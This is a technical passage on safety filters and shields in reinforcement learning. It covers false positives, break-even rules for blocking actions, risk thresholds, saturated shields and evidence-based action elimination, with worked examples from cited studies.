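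Write F(s, a) for the action that the filter executes when the agent proposes action *a* in state *s*. A perfect filter meets two conditions in every safe state:

- F(s, a) is always a safe action.
- If *a* is safe, F(s, a) = a.

The agent trains with the filter switched on, as if it were part of the environment, and the filter stays on afterwards. The theorem assumes that training starts in safe states, that rewards are bounded, and that neither the environment nor the filter changes. It has three parts:

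1. The agent stays in safe states throughout training, whatever algorithm trains it.
2. An algorithm that converges on ordinary MDPs with fixed rules and bounded rewards also converges with the filter on.
3. If the trained policy comes within ε of the best value attainable with the filter on, then the policy and filter together come within ε of the best value of any safe policy.

The proof of the third part compares two agents. In each state, the best filtered agent picks the action *a*, out of all actions, that maximises

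r(s, F(s, a)) + γ E[V(s′)],

where *r* is the immediate reward and s′ is the state that follows when the filter executes F(s, a). The best safe agent maximises r(s, a) + γ E[V(s′)] over the safe actions only. Under a perfect filter, these are the same choice. The first condition ensures that only safe actions come out of the filter, and the second ensures that every safe action can. So the two agents face the same equation for the best value, and discounting guarantees that it has only one solution.

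A false positive breaks the second condition. If the filter blocks a safe action, F no longer outputs it unless the filter substitutes it for another action. The filtered agent then chooses from a smaller set. In the corridor example, it picks the larger of 0.387 and 0.27 when 0.729 should also have been available. The rest of the theorem still holds, so training remains safe. The curve looks normal because training still converges, though to a lower value.

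Oh and colleagues tested the idea on a simulated car in Safety Gymnasium, a standard collection of safe-learning tasks. In one task, the car had to drive to a goal without touching four pillars or the surrounding wall. In the other, it had to follow the edge of a circle as fast as possible without crossing a wall. They tested two filters. One used a learned estimate of whether each situation was safe. The other simulated the proposed action followed by a fallback policy, and allowed the action only if the car could stop within 100 steps.

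Over five runs per task, the simulating filter allowed no violations. The learned filter allowed some, but fewer than occurred with constrained policy optimisation or with a standard algorithm whose episodes ended at the first violation, neither of which used a filter. Both filtered agents finished with at least as much reward as the unfiltered ones. On the circle task, the agent with the simulating filter learned fastest and earned the most reward, plausibly because it lost no time to crashes.

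Neither filter was perfect in the theorem's sense. The simulating filter blocks an action whenever its fallback can't stop the car in time, even if another policy could have kept the car safe. The experiments therefore suggest that some false positives do little harm when good substitutes exist, as they often do for a car with room to steer. They can't show that the agents reached the best safe value, because they compared the agents only with other trained agents. The researchers also tried several thresholds for the learned filter and kept the one with the highest reward and fewest violations, so they would probably have rejected an overly strict threshold.

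They advise using the most permissive safe filter available. *RECREG* (2026) describes one way to get closer to that, by continuing to train the backup policy the filter relies on. As the backup improves, the filter allows more actions, approaching the largest set it can certify within a given risk budget.

Even a perfect filter can make learning harder. Markgraf, Sawant and colleagues (2025), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning using Action Projection*, studied filters that execute the nearest safe action. Many different unsafe proposals then produce the same executed action and reward, so the learner can't tell how far each proposal was from being safe. This affects how well the agent learns, but not the best value it could reach. A common remedy is a penalty proportional to the size of the filter's correction.

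### When to remove an action

Since real filters make mistakes, somebody has to decide which doubtful actions to allow. Suppose one use of an action brings a benefit *B* if it goes well and does harm *H* if it goes badly, and the probability of harm is *p*. Allowing the use is worth (1 − p)B − pH on average, and blocking it is worth 0. So the action should be allowed only if

p < B / (B + H).

*B* is the action's benefit over its best substitute. For the corridor, *B* is 0.342. If a fall would mean a loss of 10, the agent should use the corridor only if the chance of falling is below 3.3%. If there were an identical corridor with no risk, *B* would be 0 and any risk would justify removing the first one. Suppose an upload saves a programmer five minutes but might leak data, and a leak would take 500 hours to deal with. The upload is then worth allowing only if the chance of a leak is below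 about 1 in 6,000.

A filter can therefore be right to block actions even when almost all of them are harmless. In the earlier case where 98% of the blocks by Claude Code's classifier are mistakes, blocking is still better if an unsafe action does more than about 50 times as much harm as a safe one does good.

*Counterfactually Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) builds a similar trade-off into the agent's objective, which is the outcome minus a weight times the harm. An agent can score well on this objective and still cause too much harm, so the paper also derives a separate limit on the harm. This limit is tighter when the best action is usually clearly better than the alternatives.

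Removing actions can also help an agent learn. In another task that Stappert and colleagues studied, the agent could switch off a company's air conditioning at most three times a day to keep electricity use below a limit. It failed in all 100 trials without a mask, but succeeded in all 100 with perfect forecasts and a mask that allowed switching off only when forecast demand was high enough.

Leaving bad actions in place for the agent to learn to avoid can also make it lose good ones, even without a filter. *Overcoming Valid Action Suppression in Unmasked Policy Gradient Algorithms* shows that what an agent learns from invalid actions in the states it visits can spread through the shared parts of its network and suppress valid actions in states it hasn't visited.

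Shielding helps most clearly in the worst runs. *Robust Probabilistic Shielding for Safe Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2026) is about agents that learn from a fixed set of records and cannot experiment. In one comparison, the worst 1% of runs with a shield did better on average than the typical run without one. Shielded agents with few records settled on cautious policies that earned just above zero. When they had many records, they matched the unshielded agents, so the shield did not prevent near-optimal policies on these benchmarks.

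### When a second look pays

The break-even rule applies to one use, given what the team knows today. It doesn't justify leaving the action removed forever.

Suppose an action is either always safe or always harmful, and *p* is now the probability that it is harmful. The team has removed it. A check that costs *C* and always gives the right answer would return the action with probability 1 − *p*, after which each of *n* future uses would bring the benefit *B*. The check pays if

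(1 − p) × B × n > C.

Suppose *B* is 1, *H* is 10,000 and *p* is 20%. Because *p* is far above the break-even threshold of about 0.01%, the team is right to remove the action. But if the agent would have used it 1,000 more times, a check is worth 800 on average, so the team should run the check if it costs 60. The same check would be worthwhile for any such action with more than 75 uses left. If the agent would have used the action 100 times a month, each month of delay loses 80 on average.

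Some removed actions aren't worth rechecking. If *p* were 99%, the check would be worth only 10. Discounting later uses also lowers the check's value. At a discount factor of 0.99 per use, an endless series counts as only 100 uses, so the original check is worth 80, barely more than its cost.

The team could also just try the action. The expected harm of a trial is 20% of 10,000, or 2,000, which is more than the 800 it could gain. But if *H* were only 100, the expected harm would be 20, a smaller loss than the check. The break-even rule would still forbid the trial, since 20% is far above the new threshold of about 1%. The rule leaves out what the team would learn from a trial, so it is too strict when harm is small, visible and easy to repair.

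If chance determines whether the action causes harm each time it is taken, a check can't classify the action as safe or harmful. It can only improve the estimate of *p*, so it is worth running only if the new estimate might fall below the threshold.

Checks also make mistakes. Suppose this one passes 5% of harmful actions and fails 10% of safe ones. An action that passes still has a 1.4% chance of being harmful. If the first harmful use would be obvious and the team would immediately remove the action again, the check is still worth running, because the expected benefit of 720 exceeds the 100 in expected harm plus 60 for the check. If nobody would notice the harm and it would recur at every use, the expected harm rises to 100,000 and the team should leave the action removed. Bringing the chance of harm below the 0.01% threshold would take three independent checks, and three runs of the same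 classifier are unlikely to be independent.

### Adversaries and irreversible harm

An attacker can change *p*, which these calculations treat as a fixed property of the action. An upload command might do harm once in 100,000 ordinary uses. If attackers learn that the agent can upload files again, and then plant malicious instructions in one task out of 100, the relevant probability is closer to 1%. A team should therefore estimate *p* for the conditions that will exist once the action is restored. A long record of harmless ordinary use may be a poor guide to those conditions. The team could also restore the action only where attackers have little influence, such as for uploads to one trusted repository.

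In a simulation, a designer can build a shield for the worst case. *Easy-to-Use Shielding for Reinforcement Learning* includes a shield built on the assumption that the agent's opponents behave adversarially, so the agent can learn its task without first learning to avoid them. Building such a shield requires a list of everything the opponents can do, which nobody has for attackers on the internet.

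If a single alarm permanently removes an action, an attacker can also disable a useful tool by making a harmless use of it look dangerous.

Irreversible harm limits rechecking more severely. Cohen, Catt and Hutter (2020), in *Curiosity Killed or Incapacitated the Cat and the Asymptotically Optimal Agent*, studied agents guaranteed to approach the best possible behaviour in any environment a computer could simulate. Such an agent must keep trying everything, since a course of action that failed before might work later. They proved that, with probability 1, the agent will either be destroyed or lose any ability to destroy itself. They call the second outcome incapacitation, because an advanced agent in the real world would have to lose much of its ability to act before it could no longer destroy itself. The proof assumes that no course of action earns nearly the maximum reward forever.

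If each retry has a 0.1% chance of destroying the agent, the agent has a 37% chance of surviving 1,000 retries and almost no chance of surviving 10,000. Requiring every removed action to eventually get another trial would therefore be a bad rule wherever a trial could be fatal.

An agent that explores only when it seems worthwhile may explore too little. *Golden Handcuffs make safer AI agents* (2026) points out that an agent that overestimates the downside of exploring may never find the best policy. The paper's agent hands control to trusted mentors at random times, which become rarer, and also whenever its own prospects look too poor. It can then learn to perform well without doing anything that all the mentors would avoid. Cohen and colleagues also leave exploration to a mentor, and prove that their agent eventually performs at least as well as the mentor while asking for help less and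 less often.

Mentors only partly solve the problem of wrongly removed actions, because an action that every mentor wrongly avoids may stay unused. A team can recheck an action without a live trial by running a suspect command on a disposable copy of the system, improving the model behind a shield, or asking an expert to examine the original verdict. If none of these can show whether the action is safe, and a mistake would be irreversible, the team should leave it removed, even if it is probably safe.

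## How a shield comes to block safe actions

A shield is a safety filter that engineers compute from a model of the environment, usually before the agent has tried anything. Most of its false positives therefore come from flaws in the model or from the rule that uses the model's predictions to decide which actions to allow, and few come from an unlucky early trial. Some false positives would remain even if the model were perfect.

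### Working backwards from failure

*Shields for Safe Reinforcement Learning* describes the classical construction as a game between the agent and its environment. The engineer lists the unsafe states, which the agent must never enter. For a drone on a grid, these might be the cells that contain buildings. The model also has to include every state that could follow each action. A program then works backwards:

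1. It finds every state in which each available action could lead to an unsafe state, and marks it as dangerous.
2. It finds every state in which each available action could lead to an unsafe or dangerous state, and marks that as dangerous too.
3. It repeats the second step until there is nothing new to mark.

The remaining states are safe, and the shield allows an action only if every state that could follow it is safe.

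In the article's example, buildings fill cells 5A and 5B, and the wind may push the drone to the northeast. From cell 4A, the drone can fly east, which takes it into a building with or without wind. It can also fly north, which takes it to 4B in calm air but into the building in 5B if the wind pushes it. Cell 4A is therefore dangerous even though it contains no building, and cells further away may become dangerous because they lead to it.

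This shield is maximally permissive, meaning that it never interferes with a policy that is certain to stay safe. It blocks an action in a safe state only if the action could lead to an unsafe or dangerous state, from which no policy can be certain of avoiding failure. A policy that is certain to stay safe would therefore never take that action. If the model is right, the shield is a perfect filter in Oh and colleagues' sense and does not reduce long-run performance.

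The argument works because absolute safety can be checked one step at a time. A single possible bad outcome is enough to rule out an action, regardless of the other outcomes it could have.

A maximally permissive shield doesn't guarantee good performance, though. Jin, Krasowski and Vanneaux (2025), in *Predictive Safety Shield for Dyna-Q Reinforcement Learning*, point out that a shield which intervenes only at the last moment can leave a robot oscillating or stuck at the edge of the safe region. If the agent's learned policy could lead to a block within the next several steps, their shield uses a model to search for a better route of safe actions. It may therefore override an action that is safe now. In their grid worlds, even a short lookahead could be enough to find the best path, so blocking a safe action can occasionally help the agent.

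### A coarse or inaccurate model

If the model places a building where there is really open air, the shield closes that cell. It may also close several cells around it, because the backwards marking spreads the mistake.

Engineers often make models coarse on purpose, since a realistic one can have too many states to analyse. Leaving out the air temperature does no harm if it doesn't affect the risk of a crash, but merging positions into larger cells can make the shield block safe actions. If a cell is 50 metres wide and a chimney stands in one corner, the shield has to treat the whole cell as an obstacle. Hamel-De le Court, Badings and colleagues (2026) also note in *Robust Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning* that when several real situations look identical in the simplified model, it may be impossible to certify the best safe policy without knowing more about the real environment.

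Könighofer, Rudolf and colleagues (2022), in *Online Shielding for Reinforcement Learning*, tried to avoid such simplifications by analysing only the states the agent could soon reach. In a two-player version of the computer game Snake, they calculated the risk of each turning while the snake was still moving towards the junction. Looking 17 steps ahead always took less than a second. In an earlier study of a similar problem, computing a shield in advance took about six hours for a lookahead of 10 steps.

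Their shield can also recalculate after the opponent moves. In one example, both corridors open to a snake carried a risk of collision, but the risks changed once the opponent chose its own corridor. A permanent block based on where the opponent might go would have stayed in place after the reason for it was gone.

### Treating a tiny risk as disqualifying

A classical shield treats a one-in-a-million chance of failure like a certainty. In the drone demonstration described earlier, this forced the drone onto the longest route. In other environments it rules out every route. If every sensor might fail, a shield that must guard against the worst case may block every action.

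Engineers therefore often use a limit. The shield in *Shields for Safe Reinforcement Learning* allows an action if the chance of failure within a set number of steps stays below a threshold, assuming the agent acts as safely as possible afterwards. This chance grows with the number of steps. If even the safest behaviour carries a 0.1% risk per step, the total is 2% over 20 steps but 63% over 1,000. With no time limit it approaches 100%, so no action meets the threshold.

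When every action exceeds the risk threshold, the shield needs a fallback. The one in *Easy-to-Use Shielding for Reinforcement Learning* allows only the least risky action, or several if they tie. With a 5% threshold, it would allow two actions whose risks are 0% and 4.9%. If the only two actions had risks of 6% and 6.1%, it would block the second, although the two are almost equally safe.

A δ-shield instead compares each action with the safest one available. It allows an action if

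δ × (risk of the action) ≤ (risk of the safest action),

where δ is a number between 0 and 1. Each risk is again the chance of eventual failure if the agent behaves as safely as possible afterwards. With δ = 0.5, an action may be up to twice as risky as the safest one.

Heck, Macák and colleagues (2026) proved in *Shields to Guarantee Probabilistic Safety in MDPs* that this rule can err in both directions. Suppose the risk limit is 10%. If the safest action has no risk and the only other action has a 1% risk, the agent cannot break the limit, yet the δ-shield blocks the 1% action. If the safest action has a 10% risk and another has an 18% risk, a δ-shield set to 0.5 allows both, and the second breaks the limit. An additive version instead allows a fixed amount of extra risk, so it doesn't block every risky action when the safest one has no risk. It doesn't enforce the limit either, because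 the agent can take the extra risk again at the next step.

### Treating uncertainty as danger

When engineers don't know the probabilities in the model, they have to estimate them. Hamel-De le Court and colleagues build their shield for the worst probabilities that the data leave plausible. Suppose an action's only danger is an immediate crash, and it has never crashed in *n* trials. The top of the 95% confidence interval for its crash probability, calculated by their method, is

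1 − 0.025^(1/n).

After 20 trials without a crash, the upper bound on the crash probability is still 17%. With a 5% limit, the shield would block the action until it had completed 72 trials without a crash. A real model contains many unknown probabilities, and their intervals must all be right at once. With 1,000 unknown probabilities and the same overall confidence, the action would need 207 crash-free trials before the shield allowed it.

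Hamel-De le Court and colleagues collected their data in a simulator, where they could try every action in every state. In a live system, a shield computed after 20 trials would block the action, and the other 52 trials would never happen. This is one reason to keep updating a shield as new data arrive, as *Adaptive Probabilistic Shielding by Learning MDPs for Safe Reinforcement Learning* does.

They tested their shields on two versions each of three tasks, with between 10 and 20,000 samples for each action in each state. With few samples, the agents stayed well within the safety limit but earned less reward than they could have. In a slippery version of Pacman, the smallest samples left so much uncertainty that no shield could meet the limit. With more data, the rewards came close to those earned with a shield built from the true probabilities.

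They also tested a shield that treated the estimated probabilities as exact, so 20 trials without a crash would count as no risk. It often earned high rewards but frequently broke the safety limit when samples were small or moderate. Some of the extra caution was therefore necessary, even though it blocked safe actions.

### Forgetting the risks already taken

Many shields use only the current state to judge an action. *Shields for Safe Reinforcement Learning* illustrates the problem with this through an agent that repeatedly chooses between a cautious action, A, and a riskier one, B. The overall risk of failure may not exceed 10%, which allows the agent to use B once.

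If the shield always allows B because the agent could use only A from then on, the agent can use B every time. At a 10% risk per use, four uses give a 34% chance of failure. If the shield always blocks B, it also blocks policies that use B only once and stay within the limit. A shield with memory can allow B once and then block it.

The article nevertheless favours allowing B each time. Shields with a memory tend to be conservative and hard to compute, and they count past risks against the agent even when nothing went wrong. Whether blocking the second B is a false positive depends on what the limit covers. The risk that the agent has already survived is irrelevant if the limit applies to each decision, but it must count if the limit means that an operator will accept losing one drone in ten over a whole delivery.

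### Why a perfect model isn't enough

Heck and colleagues proved that when the limit on risk applies to the whole run, even a shield with a perfect model and a complete memory may have to block safe policies. Their example has only five states. Imagine a coin toss that sends the agent into a left or a right room. Each room has a harmless lever and a destructive one, and the limit on the chance of destruction is 50%.

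A policy that pulls the destructive lever only in the left room, or only in the right room, ends in destruction half the time, so it counts as safe under this limit. A policy that pulls it in both rooms always ends in destruction.

Suppose the agent is in the left room and tries to pull the destructive lever. A shield that never interferes with a safe policy has to allow this, because the agent may have a policy that would have been harmless in the right room. For the same reason, it has to allow the destructive lever in the right room. But then it also allows a policy that pulls the destructive lever in both rooms. So no shield can enforce the limit and also allow every safe policy.

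The 50% limit is only for convenience, and a similar example exists for every limit strictly between 0 and 100%. For a limit of 10%, the first step could destroy the agent with probability 5%, send it to each room with probability 5%, and otherwise end the task safely. One destructive lever then brings the total risk to exactly 10%, and two bring it to 15%.

In this environment, the shield has to block a safe policy even though it has complete information about what each lever does. It lacks information about what the agent would have done in the other room, which no record of a single run contains. Calling the block a false positive requires the same information, because the same pull is acceptable as part of one policy and unacceptable as part of another. The result is consistent with the theorem about perfect filters, which concerns policies that are certain to avoid failure. Not every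 environment forces this choice. If no policy could exceed the limit, for instance, the shield would have nothing to block.

The proof assumes that the shield learns about the policy only from the choices the agent makes during the run. Hamel-De le Court and colleagues avoid this problem by making the agent commit in advance, at each step, to how it will divide its remaining risk allowance among the possible next states. Before the coin toss, the agent with a 50% allowance could assign 100% to the left room and 0% to the right, and the shield would then allow the destructive lever only on the left. They prove that, under some conditions, this shield is safe and lets the agent earn essentially as much reward as the best safe policy. The agent has to learn how to divide its allowance as well as how to act, and in practice the researchers used a rule of thumb for the division.

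### Optimistic, pessimistic and saturated shields

Without such a commitment, a shield must assume something about the branches the agent didn't take. Heck and colleagues define an optimistic shield, which assumes the agent would have made the safest choices there. It adds up the extra risk the agent has taken so far, weighting each step by the probability of reaching it. In the left room, the destructive lever adds 50% × 100% = 50%, which is within the limit, so the shield allows it. It allows the destructive lever in the right room for the same reason. An optimistic shield never blocks a safe policy, but it also allows the agent to pull the destructive lever in both rooms.

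Their pessimistic shield assumes that the agent would have made the most dangerous choices on every other branch. In the left room, it assumes that the destructive lever on the right has already used up the 50% limit, so it blocks the one on the left. In the right room, it blocks the right lever for the same reason. The limit always holds, but the shield blocks both policies that pull only one destructive lever.

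A saturated shield lies between the two. It enforces the limit, and allowing any additional policy would break that limit. In the example, one saturated shield lets the agent pull the destructive lever only on the left, and another only on the right. Others allow it on both sides with limited probability, such as up to 30% on the left and 70% on the right. None is mathematically better than the others, so the designer has to decide which behaviour is worth keeping.

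Heck and colleagues prove that saturated shields always exist, but the proof gives no general way to compute one, so they approach one gradually, using a log of the agent's choices. A program starts with a shield that allows only the safest actions. It then goes through the log in order, allowing each choice if the enlarged shield would still enforce the limit on every possible policy. The order of the log affects which actions the shield ends up blocking. If a visit to the left room comes first, the shield allows the destructive lever there and must then block it in the right room. A nearly useless action early in the log can use up the allowance that a valuable one needs later.

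An online version starts without a log and updates after each run. It blocks a new risky choice the first time the agent proposes it, then allows it in later runs if there is room within the limit. Updating in the middle of a run would avoid that first block, but it would be unsafe. The shield would allow the destructive lever in whichever room the agent entered, so it would not block a policy that pulls the destructive lever in both rooms.

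### How much the shields allowed

Heck and colleagues compared the shields on a slippery corridor with a pit, two drone deliveries and a battery management problem. They tested each task with a greedy agent that ignored safety, a timid one trained to prefer safer choices, and one that acted at random. The table gives some of the results for a 20% limit on the risk of failure. The last four columns show the share of the agent's choices that each shield allowed over the first 50 steps.

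| Task and agent | Risk without a shield | Classical | Additive δ-shield | Built from a log, with memory | Built from a log, no memory |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Corridor, greedy | 12.5% | 2.0% | 73.5% | 96.8% | 73.5% |
| Small drone map, greedy | 24.0% | 20.7% | 100% (over the limit) | 65.6% | 23.9% |
| Small drone map, timid | 1.4% | 55.4% | 100% | 85.5% | 64.0% |
| Large drone map, greedy | 91.2% | 16.0% | 91.5% | 74.3% | 16.0% |
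| Battery power, greedy | 47.9% | 77.1% | 100% (over the limit) | 90.8% | 92.4% |

In the corridor, the greedy agent didn't need a shield because its risk was already below the limit, but the classical shield still blocked 98% of the agent's choices. The timid drone was even safer, yet even the shield with a memory blocked about one in seven of the drone's choices.

The additive δ-shield often allowed the most actions, but on two of these tasks it had no effect and the agent exceeded the limit. The optimistic shield was worse, letting the risk reach 59% on the large drone map. The pessimistic shield allowed about as few actions as the classical one, despite its more elaborate definition.

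Memory usually helped a great deal, but not on the battery task. A shield without a memory can learn faster from a limited log because it applies what it has allowed in a state to every later visit. In the corridor, the shield with a memory allowed 96.8% of the greedy agent's choices when the limit was 20%, but only 20.2% when it was 10%. At 5%, it allowed 2.0%, the same as the classical shield.

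These figures measure how much the shields allowed, so they don't show how much reward the blocked choices would have earned. The shields also used the exact probabilities. A shield that used an estimated model would also have the errors described above.

### Training with a shield and running without it

Könighofer and colleagues measured performance in a version of Snake that a player wins by eating all its apples first or by cutting off the opponent. They trained some neural-network agents with a strict shield, which blocked any turn with more than a 1% risk of collision, and others with a loose shield, which had a 50% threshold. Both groups earned more reward during training than an agent without a shield. The strict shield did slightly worse than the loose one because it kept the snake away from apples whenever there was a small risk, which gave the opponent time to eat its own.

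Some of the shields also gave the agent a penalty of 100 points for every action they blocked. After training, the researchers played 1,000 games with each agent, first without a shield and then with the strict one. These are the results for agents whose rewards encouraged them to cut the opponent off:

| Shield during training | Wins without a shield | Wins with the strict shield |
|---|---|---|
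| None | 870 | 913 |
| Strict | 698 | 906 |
| Strict, with penalties | 776 | 919 |
| Loose, with penalties | 741 | 925 |

Every agent won more games with the strict shield than without it, so in this game the collisions it prevented mattered more than the opportunities it blocked. When tested without a shield, the agents trained with one did much worse than the agent trained without one. The shield had kept them from colliding during training, so they had not learned which turns to avoid. The penalties only partly made up for this. The researchers suggest that the agents found the penalties hard to learn from because they applied to turns that might lead to a collision several steps later, rather than to the move that caused it.

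This makes it hard to judge a shield by switching it off. With the shield off, the agent trained under the strict shield won 698 games instead of 906, while the agent trained without a shield won 870, also playing without one. Much of the drop therefore came from what the shielded agent had never learned, so the drop is weak evidence that nearly all the blocked turns were dangerous.

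## Eliminating actions from learned evidence

A filter can learn from advice or experience which actions to remove, without a model of the environment. Researchers have proved that, under certain conditions, several such filters keep every good action, either always or with high probability. Those conditions often don't hold in practice. In some of the proofs, an action is good only if it earns the most reward, so the filter may still remove safe actions that earn less.

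### A margin for error

Abel, Salvatier and colleagues (2017), in *Agent-Agnostic Human-in-the-Loop Reinforcement Learning*, considered a human adviser who can roughly estimate the value of each action, meaning the discounted reward an agent can expect if it takes the action once and behaves optimally afterwards. Suppose these estimates are never wrong by more than *b*. The paper's rule removes an action only if its estimate is more than 2*b* below the highest estimate in the same state.

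The best action is never eliminated. Its estimate is at most *b* below its true value, and any other action's estimate is at most *b* above that value, because no action has a higher true value. No other estimate can therefore exceed the best action's estimate by more than 2*b*.

Every surviving action's true value is within 4*b* of the best action's. Its estimate is at most 2*b* below the best action's estimate, which is at most *b* below the best action's true value. The survivor's estimate may also be up to *b* too high, so the gap between the true values is at most 4*b*.

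In this example, *b* = 5 and the highest estimate is 103, so the rule removes anything below 93. The last column shows what happens if the adviser halves the margin.

| Action | True value | Estimate | Margin of 10 | Margin of 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| North | 100 | 95 | kept | removed |
| East | 98 | 103 | kept | kept |
| South | 90 | 94 | kept | removed |
| West | 80 | 78 | removed | removed |

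The tighter margin removes north, the best action. The agent then loses 2 points if it faces the choice once, but 200 if it faces the same choice at every step with a discount factor of 0.99. An adviser can also choose the tighter margin by mistake, if she believes her estimates are accurate to within 2.5 points when they can be off by 5.

The correct margin also removes West, even though West may be safe. Removing it does no harm until circumstances change. In the earlier corridor example, the corridor was worth 0.729 and the detour 0.387. If the agent can't turn back once it enters the detour, and *b* is 0.08, the rule is certain to remove the detour. If the corridor later closes, the agent will be left with the small reward, worth 0.27.

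In *Safety Through Permissibility*, Politowicz, Mazumder and Liu (2024) have the user write a single list of actions to block, which deliberately combines unsafe actions with ones that are never optimal. They found that this speeds up learning in deterministic environments. But an engineer who later reads the list can't tell which actions were dangerous and which were merely inferior at the time, and may need to restore the inferior ones whenever the task changes.

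### Small losses at every step

Abel and colleagues also state that the agent's total value is never more than 4*b* below the optimum. Their proof doesn't establish this. It covers a single inferior action followed by optimal behaviour, whereas a learning agent may choose an inferior action at every step. By the performance difference lemma, the total shortfall can then reach

4b / (1 − γ),

where γ is the discount factor. With *b* = 5 and γ = 0.99, that is 2,000 instead of 20. To keep the total within 20, the adviser's estimates would have to be accurate to within 0.05.

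The corridor gives a counterexample. Suppose the agent can step away from the entrance and come back. Stepping away once delays the reward by two steps, so the action's value is 0.9⁵ = 0.590, which is 0.139 below the optimum. If *b* is 0.04, the rule may leave this action available, because 0.139 is less than 4*b* = 0.16. An agent that keeps stepping away and coming back never collects the reward, so it loses the full 0.729.

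With the correct bound, an agent can still learn the best policy, because the best action remains available in every state. However, the agent does not get the promised protection while it is learning.

Very rough estimates are enough to rule out catastrophic actions. In one of the paper's grid worlds, reaching the goal earns 1 point and falling into lava loses 200. Estimates accurate only to within 40 points would be useless for choosing a route, but the rule would still remove every step into lava and keep the best route.

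Abel and colleagues tested catastrophe prevention in Catcher, a simplified version of the video game Pong, after adding a large penalty for moving the paddle too fast. A program that checked the speed stood in for the human and blocked the dangerous actions. Over 400,000 actions, the unprotected agent learned to avoid high speeds and nearly caught up with the protected one, but its total return was about five times worse. In a second experiment, a taxi had to deliver a passenger, and a program blocked attempts to drop the passenger anywhere but the destination. Two learning algorithms earned substantially more reward with the block. Both programs blocked only actions that were bad, so the results show the value of correct pruning but provide little evidence about the effects of mistaken pruning.

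In the catastrophe protocol, the program stores each action the human blocks, so she can stop watching once the agent has tried every catastrophic action. If she blocks a harmless action by mistake, the program keeps blocking it after she stops watching. For tasks with too many states to list, Abel and colleagues suggest training a classifier on her decisions. They warn that the classifier would have to recognise every catastrophic action even though the situations the agent meets keep changing.

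### Waiting for enough evidence

A learner can calculate its margin of error from data, and the margin shrinks as evidence accumulates. *Best-Arm Identification with Noisy Actuation* (2026) uses this approach for bandit problems, in which a learner repeatedly chooses among options with unknown average rewards. The learner drops an option only when the top of that option's plausible range is below the bottom of another's. If the ranges contain the true averages, the learner never drops the best option, and it drops an inferior one once the true difference exceeds four margins, by the same 2*b* and 4*b* argument as before, with the shrinking margin as *b*.

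*Optimal Arm Elimination Algorithms for Combinatorial Bandits* (2025) notes that mistakenly dropping the best option would make the loss grow in proportion to the number of rounds. If the next best option is 0.1 worse per round, the loss over 10,000 rounds is 1,000.

*Learn What Not to Learn* (Zahavy, Haroush and colleagues, 2018) applied confidence margins to agents with hundreds of possible actions, most of them useless in any given situation. After each action, the environment sends an elimination signal, which is 1 if the action was invalid in that state and 0 if valid. In the text adventure Zork, the signal comes from replies such as "you cannot take that". The paper assumes that every action an optimal policy might choose is valid.

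The filter describes each state by a list of numbers, x(s), and predicts the signal as a weighted sum of them, with separate weights for each action. This is called a linear contextual bandit. The filter removes an action in state *s* only if

predicted signal − √(β x(s)ᵀV⁻¹x(s)) > ℓ.

The matrix *V* summarises the states where the agent has tried the action, so the margin is small in states similar to those where the agent has often tried it. β controls how cautious the filter is, and ℓ is the highest average signal that a valid action can have.

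If the agent has tried the action *n* times in the same state, the margin is at most √(β/n). At the experiments' settings of β = 0.5 and ℓ = 0.6, an action that triggered the signal every time would be removed after about four tries. A valid action that triggers the signal by chance 30% of the time has a 0.8% chance of doing so on all of its first four tries. A filter that removed actions after a single bad signal would have a 30% chance of removing it on the first try.

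In the theory, β grows slowly with experience, which keeps the chance of ever removing a valid action below a chosen level δ. Zahavy and colleagues prove that Q-learning, a standard algorithm that estimates the value of each action, then converges to the right values for all valid actions with probability at least 1 − δ, as long as the agent keeps trying every action the filter hasn't removed. This works because, if the filter removes only actions that no optimal policy uses, the smaller problem has the same solution as the original.

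In the full game of Zork, which has a maximum score of 350, the elimination agent scored 39 after a million steps when choosing from 131 actions taken from a tutorial. An earlier agent with about 150 actions had scored 13.5. With 1,227 actions, the elimination agent scored 16, compared with 8.8 for an earlier agent with about 500. Another million steps raised its score with 131 actions to 44 but left its score with 1,227 actions at 16, so elimination apparently didn't make up for the larger set. On a smaller quest with 215 actions, it did about as well as an agent given only 35 relevant actions from the start.

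### The price of being sure

Waiting for strong evidence before removing an action protects good actions, but it also means trying bad ones. Zahavy and colleagues show that the agent tries each invalid action in a state at most 4β/(u − ℓ)² + 1 times, where *u* is the lowest average signal of an invalid action. With the Zork settings and *u* = 1, that is at most 13 times. As with apple tasting, these tries are harmless in a text game but not when the action is a command that could wipe a disk.

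*Instance-Dependent Regret for CMDPs with Step-Wise Constraints* (Zuo, Stradi and colleagues, 2026) extended this approach to safety limits. Each action has an unknown average cost, and the agent should keep this cost below a known limit at every step. The algorithm removes an action if even the lowest plausible estimate of its cost exceeds the limit, or if the agent has seen the action lead to a state where no action seems safe. With high probability, the algorithm never removes a safe action.

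The lowest plausible cost is the observed average minus √(2ι/n), where n is the number of times the action has been tried and ι is a logarithmic term that depends on the size of the problem and the required confidence. In a problem with 10 states, 4 actions, 10 steps per episode, 1,000 episodes and a confidence parameter of 5%, it would take about 271 tries to remove an action whose true average cost is 0.9 when the limit is 0.5, assuming the observed average matches the true one.

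Zuo and colleagues also prove that any reliable rule needs a minimum number of tries, which grows with the inverse square of the gap between the action's cost and the limit. Halving the gap therefore quadruples the minimum. If an action is dangerous only because it leads to a bad state 1% of the time, the minimum grows roughly a hundredfold, since the agent has to reach that state before it can learn what happens there.

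The algorithm recalculates its list before every episode, but this can restore a removed action only in limited cases. If an action's own cost looked too high and other actions remain in that state, the agent collects no new data on it, so it stays removed. If every action in a state looks unsafe, the agent chooses from the full set again, and the new data could restore one.

With perfect feedback, the agent needs far fewer invalid attempts. *Confessions of a Masked MDP* (Reboul, Croissant and Halconruy, 2026) assumes that each attempt reveals an exact score, which is a weighted sum of *d* known features and is positive for valid actions. An agent that avoids every action it can already rule out makes at most *d* invalid attempts. The paper sorts actions into certified valid, certified invalid and uncertified, and its basic algorithm treats uncertified actions as available. Many filters would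 benefit from an uncertified category, which a safety function that returns only 0 or 1 lacks.

### When the guarantee fails

Random errors in the elimination signal do little harm because they average out over enough tries. Zahavy and colleagues tested elimination in a grid world where the signal was wrong up to 40% of the time, and it stopped helping only when the signal was almost completely random.

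More data don't correct consistent errors. If a faulty sensor flags a safe action 70% of the time and ℓ is 0.6, the filter becomes more likely to remove the action as data accumulate. The guarantee doesn't apply in this case because it assumes that the average signal for a valid action stays below ℓ.

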